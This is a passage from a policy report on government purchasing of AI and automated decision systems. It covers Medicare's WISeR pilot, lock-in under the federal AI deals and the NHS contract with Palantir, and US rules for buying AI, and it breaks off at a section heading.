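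The agency has some evidence that prior authorization works. When the agency introduced it for a few outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell by almost a third in four years, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of prior authorization for ambulance trips found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Patients in Medicare Advantage plans, which use prior authorization much more than traditional Medicare, receive about 9% fewer low-value services.

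None of these earlier Medicare checks paid the reviewer per refusal, so they support prior authorization better than WISeR's fee. The 25% estimate is also a poor guide to what the pilot could save. CMS cites a congressional advisory body's estimate that traditional Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Even the higher figure is well under 1% of the roughly $1 trillion a year that all of Medicare cost.

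*Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, predicts a modest effect in the first year. Skin substitutes account for most of the spending on the targeted treatments, and that spending grew mainly because prices rose. Refusing some requests doesn't lower prices, and CMS has separately standardised what it pays for skin substitutes across the country.

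A reasonable argument for paying by results is that CMS pays only a share of the money the reviews save, whereas under an ordinary contract it would pay for every review even if the reviews saved nothing. Medicare's claims contractors recover the cost of their reviews, so they have no particular reason to find waste. Medicare has long paid companies called recovery auditors a share of the overpayments they find. However, these auditors look at bills Medicare has already paid, so the patient has had the treatment and the dispute is over the doctor's money. WISeR pays a similar commission for reviews done before treatment, when a mistake can leave the patient without care.

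Even the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste (CCAGW) objects, in *Unaccountable Care* (2026), that the pilot creates new incentives to deny care and that CMS introduced it without formal public input.

### What patients and hospitals report

Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, used to drive two and a half hours each quarter for a spinal injection. In February he made the trip and learned that he needed approval. He had to return about a month later, for a total of ten hours on the road (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, KFF Health News). His case involved no refusal and would not appear in any count of wrong decisions.

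In April the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, and Senator Maria Cantwell published the results. Hanson reports that procedures which used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. The pilot also moved part of the cost of checking claims onto hospitals, which had hired staff to handle the paperwork.

The survey is small, and hospitals have an interest in the answer because they lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment. But CMS's own letters describe similar backlogs in other states, so there is little reason to doubt the delays. How much harm they did is less clear. Doctors in Ohio wrote of patients in tears and of three who were waiting for surgery on broken vertebrae, but the letters do not show what happened to individual patients afterwards.

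The case for delay depends on the treatments being elective. CMS said it had tried to exclude services that could put patients at risk if delayed. But its internal plan from June 2025 considered adding more urgent services in later years, including air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans. A three-week backlog would do much more harm for these services.

### What the first study measured

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects in JAMA, a medical journal, on October 26, 2026. They used Cosmos, a database of patient records from hospitals and clinics that use Epic's software, to compare how the number of procedures changed in the six pilot states and in other states during the first six months of 2026.

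*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted treatments fell by about 20%. Treatments outside the programme showed no significant change. A general slump in medical care in the pilot states, for example from bad weather or a staff shortage, would probably have reduced those treatments too.

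The counts include patients with other kinds of insurance, whom the new rules do not cover, so the fall among traditional Medicare patients was probably larger. For example, if Medicare patients normally received half of the injections and nobody else's treatment changed, a 15% overall fall would mean a 30% fall among them. The figures also come only from providers that use Epic's software and share their records, and small independent pain clinics may behave differently.

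The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* states that the study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they went without. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) also reports a fall in services without judging their value. The fall fits both the government's account, in which doctors stopped offering poor treatments, and the hospitals' account, since a procedure would also count as not done if the patient was still waiting for it in June. Some of the fall may therefore disappear in later data as delayed patients get their treatment.

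Doctors may also have stopped requesting approval, either because they knew a request would fail or because it was too much trouble. The companies earn nothing from requests that nobody makes, so Medicare keeps all of those savings, whether or not the patient needed the treatment. The refusal counts that EFF obtained would not include requests that were never made.

CMS says it will watch for signs that patients' problems persist, such as more surgery, more prescriptions for pain medicine, and more emergency visits or deaths. An independent evaluator will also study the pilot. These measures may reveal serious harm across thousands of people, but are much less likely to detect someone who simply lives with more pain, which is the main risk when a company wrongly refuses an injection for back pain.

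### Who makes the decision

Some members of Congress were uneasy about the pilot before it began. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Lloyd Doggett and 40 colleagues sent a letter about it in July 2025. That December, four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, whether CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress first.

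The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can then vote to cancel them. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, argued that its notice announcing WISeR was only guidance and that the pilot didn't change what Medicare covers. In May 2026, GAO rejected both arguments in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

GAO's main reason was that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the claims contractors to the companies. The contractors still formally approve or reject each claim, but they have to follow the companies' decisions. GAO relied on a 1982 appeals court ruling that changing who decides Medicare claims can substantially affect people's rights, even if the coverage rules stay the same. It added that the new reviewers use different technology and earn money by reducing payments, and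 that either difference could change the outcome of a claim. Doctors had little choice about taking part, since they had to either ask for approval first or face a review afterwards.

GAO said the pilot's effects on coverage were still unclear, and that it had to judge the notice by its possible effects rather than wait for results. It did not find that the companies were making bad decisions, and its opinion did not stop the programme.

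About a week later, Democrats in both chambers introduced resolutions to cancel WISeR (Fierce Healthcare, *House and Senate Democrats move to overturn CMS' WISeR*). The Act gives such resolutions a faster path to a vote. In June, Democrats asked CMS for more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up the repeal.

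Some Republicans also have doubts about WISeR. In June the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, and Hanson describes the next spending bill as a possible way to end WISeR. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, but a repeal resolution would still need the president's signature. A ban inside a larger spending bill would be harder for the president to veto.

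### Who answers for a harmful refusal

Suppose a company wrongly refuses to approve a spinal injection, and the patient goes without it and spends months in pain. CMS wrote the coverage rules and chose the company, whose software and clinician assessed the request. The claims contractor has no part in it, because the injection was never given and there is no bill to reject.

If a patient is treated despite a refusal, a successful appeal makes Medicare pay the doctor's bill, and the courts can review the case once the appeals run out. A successful case usually covers the treatment but not the pain or the delay. A patient who went without treatment is worst off, because there is no bill for Medicare to pay.

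The company answers mainly to CMS, which can demand a plan, withhold payments or end the agreement. CMS threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, but such penalties don't go to patients. Patients also have narrower legal routes against the company than citizens had against vendors elsewhere. The civil rights statute that let claims proceed against Michigan's software companies applies to people who use state power, and WISeR is a federal programme. A malpractice claim would have to treat the company's reviewer as the patient's doctor, which is hard to argue when the reviewer never met the patient.

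If a patient gives up after a wrong refusal, probably no one compensates them for the harm. CMS no longer risks paying for reviews that save nothing, and the company takes on the cost of the reviews, but the patient bears the harm of a wrong refusal unless somebody overturns it. Even then, the company loses little more than the fee it earned and the cost of the second review. The fee works much like a liability cap, set at a quarter of the price of the treatment.

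CMS could change this without abandoning payment by results. It could pay the same for a correct approval as for a correct refusal and measure both with random audits, although it would then have to pay for reviews that save no money. It could also charge the company for each overturned refusal, as well as taking back the fee. In the invented example, where 20 of the 100 wrong refusals were overturned, the company would lose money on the 100 only if the charge were at least $1,540 per overturned refusal, more than three times the fee.

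## The $1 federal AI deals and the NHS data platform: what leaving a supplier involves

A government that is unhappy with a vendor can also leave, as CMS could when the WISeR agreements come up for renewal after three years. The threat to leave is credible only if the agency has a replacement it can use immediately. In 2025 American federal agencies began using AI models that cost them about a dollar, and by late 2026 two of the three main suppliers had started charging by use. England's National Health Service (NHS) could have left Palantir, which supplies its data platform, in early 2027. Ministers instead extended the contract by two years, after a review reportedly found that nobody could replace the company in time.

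### What ties an agency to an AI product

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, which office staff mostly use to draft, search and summarise. They become part of an automated decision system when an agency uses them on people's cases, as Nevada plans to do with Google's tool for unemployment appeals.

An agency's documents are usually easier to move to a new supplier than the work built around them. Staff who use a model for a recurring task write instructions for it, called prompts, and revise them until that model's answers are good enough. Another model given the same prompts may format its answers in a way the agency's other software can't read, or make mistakes that staff haven't learned to look for, so the agency has to revise the prompts and test them again on cases with known answers.

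A product may also store things in its own format, such as a search index of the agency's files or the links to the agency's other software. Staff habits add to the lock-in, as with any vendor's software.

All of this grows with use, and a price near zero encourages use. Once the introductory price ends, the supplier can raise its charges by nearly as much as it would cost the agency to move. If rebuilding and retesting would cost $500,000, the agency would lose money by leaving to avoid an increase that adds $400,000 over the life of the system.

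Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares the 2025 deals with the "free" security upgrade Microsoft gave federal customers after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s. Dudley draws the same lesson from both, that there is no such thing as a free lunch.

### From a dollar to a metered bill

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, made the AI deals through a programme called OneGov. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for ChatGPT, and Google charged $0.47 for a year of Gemini. Anthropic offered Claude for Government at $1 per user. All three offers were due to end on September 30, 2026.

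OpenAI settled first, agreeing on September 10 to sell agencies its models at half price until December 31, 2028, with no access fee or spending commitment (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). It also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month. State, local and tribal governments can use the deal, so it is open to the kinds of agencies that run unemployment insurance and Medicaid.

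Anthropic extended its old offer by a month. Then, on October 27, it agreed to a 40% discount with no minimum purchase, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Google has only extended its deal. Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, describes a first extension that ran out on November 15 and a second that appeared on a GSA website two days later. The second ends on February 28, 2027, so an agency that relies on Gemini doesn't know what it will pay in March.

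Federal agencies plan their budgets more than a year ahead, and the new fiscal year began on October 1. OpenAI's customers learned their new terms three weeks before that date, and Anthropic's learned theirs almost four weeks after it.

### How a metered bill grows

Under the new deals, agencies pay for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In an example with invented prices and usage, an agency's 10,000 staff each ask 10 questions a day on 220 working days, which makes 22 million questions a year. The supplier's list price is $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. For an average question, the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500, which costs 2.75 cents at list price. The year's questions cost $605,000, or $302,500 with a 50% discount.

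The next year, 500 of the staff begin using the model as an agent that carries out a long task in many steps without a prompt for each one. It rereads the case file at every step. A task of 50 steps, each reading 40,000 tokens and writing 1,000, costs $11.25 at list price, about 400 times as much as a question. If each of the 500 runs four such tasks a day, they add almost $2.5 million to the discounted bill.

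| | Bill for the year |
|---|---|
| Introductory offer | $1 |
| 50% discount, questions only | $302,500 |
| 50% discount, 500 staff also run agents | $2,777,500 |
| The same use with a 40% discount | $3,333,000 |
| The same use at list price | $5,555,000 |

The 500 heavy users are 5% of the staff but account for 89% of the discounted bill. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester quoted by Wilkinson, warned in August that "a small group of power users" can drive costs. Gartner, another research firm, says suppliers don't clearly explain how they count tokens, which makes bills hard to predict.

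Paying by use can cost an agency less than a flat fee. A flat fee of $15 per user per month would cost this agency $1.8 million a year, six times its discounted bill for questions alone. The agency could also cap its spending, although a cap that took effect in July would stop work people have come to depend on. Competition may well push prices down by 2028, but a percentage discount would not protect the agency if they rose. If OpenAI raised its list price by 30%, an agency paying half would also pay 30% more.

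### The claimed savings

In August, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (Robles, 2026) reported GSA's running total of savings. By September, GSA put the total at nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. Will's account of the announcement doesn't explain how GSA calculated the savings, so readers have to infer the method from the figures.

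The AI share is $400 per employee. A licence at $15 a month for all 3.5 million would cost $630 million a year, so two or three such products could plausibly add up to about $1.4 billion. This suggests that GSA took the usual commercial price of the tools and subtracted the dollar or so that agencies paid. If so, the total overstates the savings, because few agencies would have bought several AI products for every employee at full price. OpenAI says just over one million government employees have access to ChatGPT, and that figure may include people outside the federal government.

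Agencies got a year of capable software for almost nothing, which was worth something. To find the net saving, GSA would have to subtract what agencies spend after that year because of habits they formed during it.

### Competing suppliers and no minimum purchase

A federal office using ChatGPT is far better placed to leave its supplier than Indiana was with IBM or New Hampshire with Deloitte. Two other companies sell comparable models through the same programme, and under OpenAI's and Anthropic's new terms the office can stop buying without owing anything. OneGov has no guaranteed minimum that would keep an agency paying for software it no longer uses. GSA officials also say they want more AI companies to join, and each one would give agencies more bargaining power.

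With no minimum purchase, an agency can easily switch models for everyday drafting and searching, where staff may need a week to adjust. Switching is harder when the model is built into claims handling. The contract doesn't charge the agency for leaving, but the agency still has to pay to rewrite and retest what it built.

The agency in the example can keep that cost down by preparing early. It could store its prompts in its own files, keep 2,000 old cases with known answers, and run them through a rival's model once a year. At $11.25 a case, that would cost $22,500, less than 1% of its $2.8 million bill. Staff time to check the answers would probably cost more than the tokens, but the agency would find out whether it could leave.

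### When the supplier is the one in trouble

An agency can also lose a supplier whose product works well. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military uses of its models, not over Claude's performance. On October 27, Wilkinson described the dispute as an ongoing legal battle in the article that announced the 40% discount for federal agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services had meanwhile given Anthropic an award without competition.

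One part of the government therefore treated the company as a danger while another negotiated a discount on its products. A military office that had built its work around Claude would have needed to rebuild it for a reason it could not have predicted from accuracy tests or service guarantees. Prompts already tested on a second model would help here as much as after a price rise.

### What the NHS bought from Palantir

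The NHS Federated Data Platform combines records that hospitals keep in separate systems, so that staff can see waiting lists, free beds and operating theatre schedules in one place. It is mainly a planning tool, and the contract does not let Palantir make decisions about patients. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for MPs, that each participating hospital trust or regional health board has its own version. NHS England, which runs the service nationally, has another.

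In November 2023 NHS England awarded the contract to a group led by Palantir, an American data analytics company, with Accenture, PwC and two others. Digital Health's *NHS England awards £330m Federated Data Platform contract to Palantir* (2023) lists Oracle and IBM among the losing bidders. According to the notice on Contracts Finder (2024), a government register, the contract is worth £182.2 million up to February 15, 2027, and could reach £330 million. The NHS isn't committed to spending either sum, because it pays for the platform based on use, much as federal agencies now pay for tokens.

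The contract can last seven years, but the NHS committed itself to only three, with options to extend by two years and then by one year twice. NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists this structure among the protections against lock-in. The first term ends in March 2027 according to the explainer, but in February 2027 according to the official notice.

At first, outsiders could not check any of this. The health department originally published the contract with most of its pages blanked out, according to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026). The campaign group says its legal action forced ministers to reveal more. NHS England now describes the published text, which includes the clauses on leaving, as "a version of the full contract". On the UK Parliament website, 38 MPs have signed a motion calling for unredacted copies of the department's agreements with Palantir.

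### Owning the design without the machine

NHS England owns whatever it commissions, including products its staff build on the platform. It also owns the "canonical data model", a shared way of recording things such as dates, beds and procedures so that every trust's data means the same thing. Palantir may not sell NHS data or train AI models on it. However, Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the existing product the platform is built on.

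| | Who controls it | If the NHS leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | NHS organisations | They can export it at any time |
| Shared data model | NHS England | It keeps the model |
| Products NHS staff built | NHS England | It keeps them, but may have to rebuild the parts that need Foundry |
| Foundry | Palantir | It loses access |

Most of the work would fall in the third row. At the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) session in June, Matt Hennessy, chief data and analytics officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault in which each trust has its own box. The trust uses some of the bank's tools to build what is in the box, and it leaves those tools behind if it moves to another bank. When the committee's chair asked whether this meant nobody would know the impact of leaving until the NHS did it, Hennessy said yes.

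Even the second row is in some doubt. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, told the same hearing that Palantir's engineers would have worked on fitting NHS knowledge into their own format. He advised MPs to seek a guarantee from Palantir that the data model contains none of the company's intellectual property. A July motion, UK Parliament's *Palantir and the NHS (No. 2)* (2026), argues that the subscription leaves the NHS without real ownership and calls for a funded exit plan with a deadline.

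NHS England replies that the platform sits on top of hospitals' own systems, which remain the primary record of each patient's care. Hospitals that left would therefore lose planning tools but keep their medical records. NHS staff also build and run many of the national products, so the NHS would keep some of the skills.

The risk of lock-in varies a lot between trusts. Greater Manchester assembled its own system from separate parts and can replace one without disturbing the others. Hennessy agreed with the chair that organisations that had very little before, and are building from scratch on Palantir's platform, are the most at risk of staying locked in. They also gain the most from it, since almost any software improves on spreadsheets and paper.

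### A choice that people called a break clause

At the June hearing the MP Ben Coleman argued that the contract would simply end in 2027 unless ministers chose to extend it, so there was no "break clause" of the kind MPs and campaigners talked about. Hennessy agreed with that description but added that the NHS would have to give notice that it was finishing. NHS England's chief data officer told MPs it would have to inform the supplier by December 2026 if it was not extending, Powell reports. So although the contract would legally end by default, in practice ministers would have had to act to leave.

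Pressure to do so had been building. In June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers. In its announcement, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), the committee urged ministers to end the contract in 2027 and either build a replacement or find a British one. In October the government agreed to write a strategy against lock-in but would not say what it would do about Palantir, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026).

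The Financial Times reported that a review had judged switching suppliers within four months too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). Campaigners at the legal group Foxglove called this nonsense. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, pointed out that Palantir must keep supporting the service for up to 24 months after the contract ends. The NHS could have given notice and still had until 2029 to move.

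On November 16 the health minister, James Frith, told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would run until 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). A tender for the next contract will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. It will favour open standards, and foreign companies may bid, but Frith did not say whether that includes Palantir. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised to invest more in Britain.

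Good Law Project claimed the announcement as a victory. Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, was less pleased because ministers could have told Palantir its contract was over but instead gave it two more years.

Either giving notice or extending the contract could have kept Palantir's software running until March 2029. Giving notice would have used up the 24 months of support by then, leaving none if the replacement came late. Extending keeps that support in reserve, but Palantir spends the two years as the regular supplier, free to sign up more trusts, instead of helping existing ones leave. Good Law Project fears this outcome and wants trusts to get help now with choosing other systems.

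### Nobody knows what the NHS would lose

The case for keeping the platform depends on how well it works. Ministers have said it could bring up to £2.4 billion in benefits over time. NHS England published figures on shorter waiting lists and extra procedures, but said that "we cannot therefore draw conclusions about cause and effect", as reported in Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*. Hennessy explained to MPs how a waiting list can shrink without anyone being treated sooner. Software that matches records finds people who have died, had their operation elsewhere or no longer need it, and staff then take them off the list. Matching records in this way is useful but does not require this platform.

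Good Law Project says that freedom of information requests showed that 29 trusts listed as beneficiaries had never used the system, and that more than 60,000 people had opted out of medical research by September over privacy concerns. The group campaigns against Palantir, so its explanation for the opt-outs calls for some caution. Opt-outs would harm research, and Palantir's charges don't account for that harm.

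An independent evaluation led by Imperial College London should settle some of this, but its final report is due in 2029. In 2027, NHS England will have to write the requirements for the next platform without that report.

### What it costs to be unready

The notice's forecast of £330 million is about £148 million above the value of the first term. Spread evenly over the four optional years, that puts the extension at roughly £37 million a year, or £74 million for two years. The actual bill depends on use and could be quite different. The NHS gets a service for this money, so it isn't all wasted, but the NHS will be paying a supplier that ministers say they don't want to depend on, at a time when that supplier knows nobody can replace it soon.

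The move itself also costs money. In 2023, before awarding the main contract, NHS England paid Palantir to prepare its existing NHS projects for the new platform. HSJ's *Palantir awarded £25m NHSE deal to ‘transition’ to federated data platform* put the price at £24.9 million, and NHS England's *Procurement* page gives the length of the contract as 12 months. Part of that money presumably kept the old services running. Palantir then won the main contract, so the projects did not change supplier. Moving many more organisations to a different company's software will almost certainly cost more, because staff will have to rebuild products and hospitals will need both systems for a while.

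The NHS could have avoided some of this by starting earlier. If a tender takes 18 months, one that began in September 2025 would have selected a supplier by March 2027, and the 24 months of support would have covered the handover. Indiana's $40 million bill for IBM's subcontracts also arose largely because the state had no replacement ready.

Shadbolt told MPs that a fully British replacement would be "a stretch", though he thought Manchester had proved what was possible with a mixture of suppliers. NHS England could test a replacement cheaply by moving one or two trusts to another system during 2027 and recording what broke. It would then know which products depend on Foundry and could write the tender accordingly.

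The timetable leaves little room for delay. If the tender opens in July 2027 and takes 18 months, the NHS will choose a winner in January 2029, about two months before Palantir's extension ends. If it opens in December 2027, the NHS will not have a winner until June 2029, after the extension has ended. It would then have to use the 24 months of support or its two remaining one-year options, and either could keep Palantir in place until March 2031, when the original seven years end.

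## United States rules on buying AI

Since 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and buy, has required federal agencies to plan, before signing a contract, how they would leave an AI supplier, and to test any AI that helps decide something important about a person. These rules do not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance, food assistance and Medicaid, so they would have made no difference in Indiana, Michigan, Arkansas or Idaho even if they had existed at the time.

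### What federal agencies must do

M-25-21, one of two memoranda OMB issued on April 3, 2025, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is the "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly serious effect, such as whether someone gets a federal benefit. A use can be high-impact even if an official signs every decision, so an agency cannot avoid the duties by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends.

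Before such a system goes live, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of its data and the harm it might do. The agency must then monitor the results, train the staff who use the system, make sure people can step in, and give those affected a way to appeal to a human. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if it would seriously obstruct critical work.

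The memorandum sets no acceptable error rate. An agency could find in testing that 84% of a fraud detector's flags are wrong, as in the invented example of 100,000 claims, and still meet the testing requirement. Officials would then have to judge for themselves whether they could control the harm.

M-25-22 covers buying. It applies to tenders opened from about the start of October 2025 and to older contracts that an agency renews after that date, so a long contract signed in 2024 can continue on its old terms for years. It tells agencies that they "must communicate clear and specific requirements" to vendors, a line that a contractors' association later quoted back at the government. The terms it asks for match the main audit and exit rights:

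- Testing and monitoring terms let the agency check the system's performance regularly throughout the contract. Wisconsin's unemployment department relied on its initial tests.
- Data terms keep the government's rights in its own data and stop the vendor from training commercial models on non-public data without explicit consent.
- Portability terms let the agency move its data, and where possible the model, to another supplier in a usable form.
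- Knowledge transfer terms oblige the vendor to pass on what staff need to run or replace the system. Michigan's auditors found in 2010 that Deloitte had not done this.

OMB's rules are instructions to federal buyers. If an agency wrongly denies someone a service, that person generally cannot sue the vendor on the grounds that its contract lacks a term OMB asked for.

The memoranda also leave out much of the software that has caused the best-documented harm. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It would cover Rotterdam's fraud model but not MiDAS, the Michigan software that treated an unanswered letter as fraud. An agency could therefore buy a rule-based system that wrongly refuses thousands of people, and none of these duties would apply.

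WISeR, the Medicare pilot, is a federal programme, so M-25-21 could apply to it. That depends largely on whether the companies' software is the principal basis for a refusal that a clinician then reviews. If it is, the duty to offer an appeal fits poorly with a process in which patients who go without the treatment have nothing to appeal.

### A standard clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiated the dollar deals for AI, has written a contract clause for agencies to use, numbered 552.239-7001. The law firm Wiley traces the clause to M-25-22 in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA published a draft in March 2026, a much narrower one in June, and the final text at the end of September.

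| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Main contractor's duty for other companies | Responsible for their compliance | Due diligence, shown by passing duties on or getting signed assurances | Best efforts to vet subcontractors that handle government data |
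| Accuracy | Commercial efforts to ensure that the system is truthful | The model "must be truthful" | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy |
| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes the problems | Until the vendor fixes the problems | At any time |
| Vendor's share of removal costs | All reasonable costs | Up to a percentage set in each contract | Up to 25% of the affected order |

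Vendors' obligations mostly became lighter, but the government's power to switch a model off became stronger. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which changes the agency's buying rules for a whole group of contracts before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on November 6. GSA can withdraw the policy until it issues a formal rule, which will go through another round of public comment.

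The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), treats any body entitled to buy through GSA as "government". Federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology from GSA's catalogue, so a state that orders a chatbot there may get the clause's protections without negotiating them. The protections don't apply if the state buys through NASPO ValuePoint or its own tender.

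The final scope has a serious gap for outsourced services. Will reports that the clause does not cover AI that a contractor uses internally, unless the contractor delivers the tool, the government has access to it, or the contracting officer decides otherwise. If an agency pays a company to review benefit claims, and the company drafts the refusals with a language model on its own computers, the clause would apparently not apply, because the agency receives the decisions but has no access to the model. This is close to Indiana's arrangement with IBM, and it is the kind of arrangement in which the agency knows least about how the work is done.

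### Testing, leaving and keeping records

The strongest part of the clause is the government's right to test. Under the March draft, an agency could run its own automated tests on the live system at any time, using tools the contractor had to supply, and could keep its test questions secret. The June revision, described in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), still allowed the questions to be kept secret. This is sensible because a vendor that knew the questions could tune its model to pass. The final text keeps the right to test for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government".

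An agency could use that last phrase to measure how often a model wrongly recommends refusing an eligible person, but the clause doesn't require it to. A general truthfulness test would not reveal this error rate, because a model can answer a thousand factual questions correctly and still misapply a rule about disabled workers' income. An agency needs both M-25-21, which requires testing of high-impact uses, and the clause, which provides the means to test them.

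The drafts went further than most of the contracts described so far in protecting agencies that leave a vendor. They gave the government ownership of what staff type into the model and what it produces, including the prompts that agencies spend months refining. The March version required exports complete enough to rebuild the data in another system, and at least 30 days of access to a new major version of a model before the old one was withdrawn. That overlap would give an agency time to run its old cases through the new model, though it would still have to pay staff to check the answers.

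In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, objected to a June provision barring extra charges that would hinder an agency from moving its data. It argued that vendors should not have to absorb the cost of unusual exports. That is reasonable for work outside the standard product, but if the exit fee were not set in advance, the agency would have to negotiate it with a supplier it is trying to leave. A fixed price list agreed at signing would address both concerns.

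The rule on deleting data could hurt members of the public. Both drafts required the vendor to delete all government data, including the model's outputs and logs, when a contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise in writing. Deletion protects privacy, but people often challenge decisions years later, as they did in Michigan, and the logs may be the only evidence of what the software did. An agency that uses a model on benefit claims needs to copy the records, or order the vendor to keep them, before the contract ends.

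### Nothing for people harmed by errors

The clause does not deal with wrong decisions about members of the public. The March draft gave them no right to notice, an explanation, an appeal or compensation, and did not require the vendor to report such errors. The later changes that Will and the law firms describe add none of these protections.

The incident reports come closest, because a vendor must tell the government about an incident within 72 hours. But the drafts took their definition of "incident" from a federal information security law, which mainly concerns threats to data and computer systems. The definition includes violations of law, so an official might argue that an unlawful refusal qualifies. That reading is hard to believe, because the rest of the provision requires forensic images and a form from the federal cybersecurity agency. A vendor would therefore probably not have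 to report that its model had wrongly advised refusing 10,000 applicants.

Another provision requires a vendor to give notice within seven days of a change that materially increases bias or makes the model's output less accurate. This would cover a bad update but not an error present from the start, like the coding faults in Arkansas's home care formula.

The March draft required AI systems that reason in steps or look up documents to summarise those steps and show their sources, so an official could see which rule or record the model had used. This could help applicants learn why an agency refused them, but only if the agency passed the information on.

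The questions GSA asked the public when it revised the clause in June help explain the omission. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists five questions, which cover the clause's scope, data ownership and accountability, the roles of the companies involved, the passing down of duties, and foreign control. GSA set out to protect government data and did not ask what should happen when a model makes a mistake about a person.

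Suppose an agency pays $2 million for a language model that drafts decisions on disability claims. The agency ends the order for cause after discovering that the model has led staff to refuse 3,000 eligible people, who lost $1,000 each. Removing the model and restoring the old process costs $700,000. Under the final cap, the vendor owes at most $500,000 of this and the agency pays the other $200,000. The calculation does not include the $3 million that the applicants lost.

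The agency could try to recover that sum under other parts of the contract, but the standard federal terms for commercial products have long excluded consequential damages for defects in anything the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. The agency and the vendor could dispute whether wrongly refused benefits count as consequential damages, much as Indiana and IBM argued for years over the cost of the hybrid system. To avoid that dispute, an agency has to write a warranty about error rates into its own order.

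Much of the public debate was about politics. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and both drafts combined a duty of truthfulness with a ban on ideological slant. The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of dogma. Under both drafts, vendors owed removal costs only if the government ended a contract over these principles. The final text dropped most of this. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who welcomed the change and called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the phrase could mean very different things to different people, whereas the vendor and the agency could both calculate a wrongful refusal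 rate.

The drafts also addressed whether a supplier may limit what agencies do with its model. In March, GSA proposed to bar models from refusing requests because of their suppliers' own policies. Law firms disagree about whether this ban remained in June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists it among the provisions that stayed, while Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA removed it. Such a ban could remove safeguards such as a supplier's rule against using its model to refuse benefits without human review.

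### Who answers for somebody else's model

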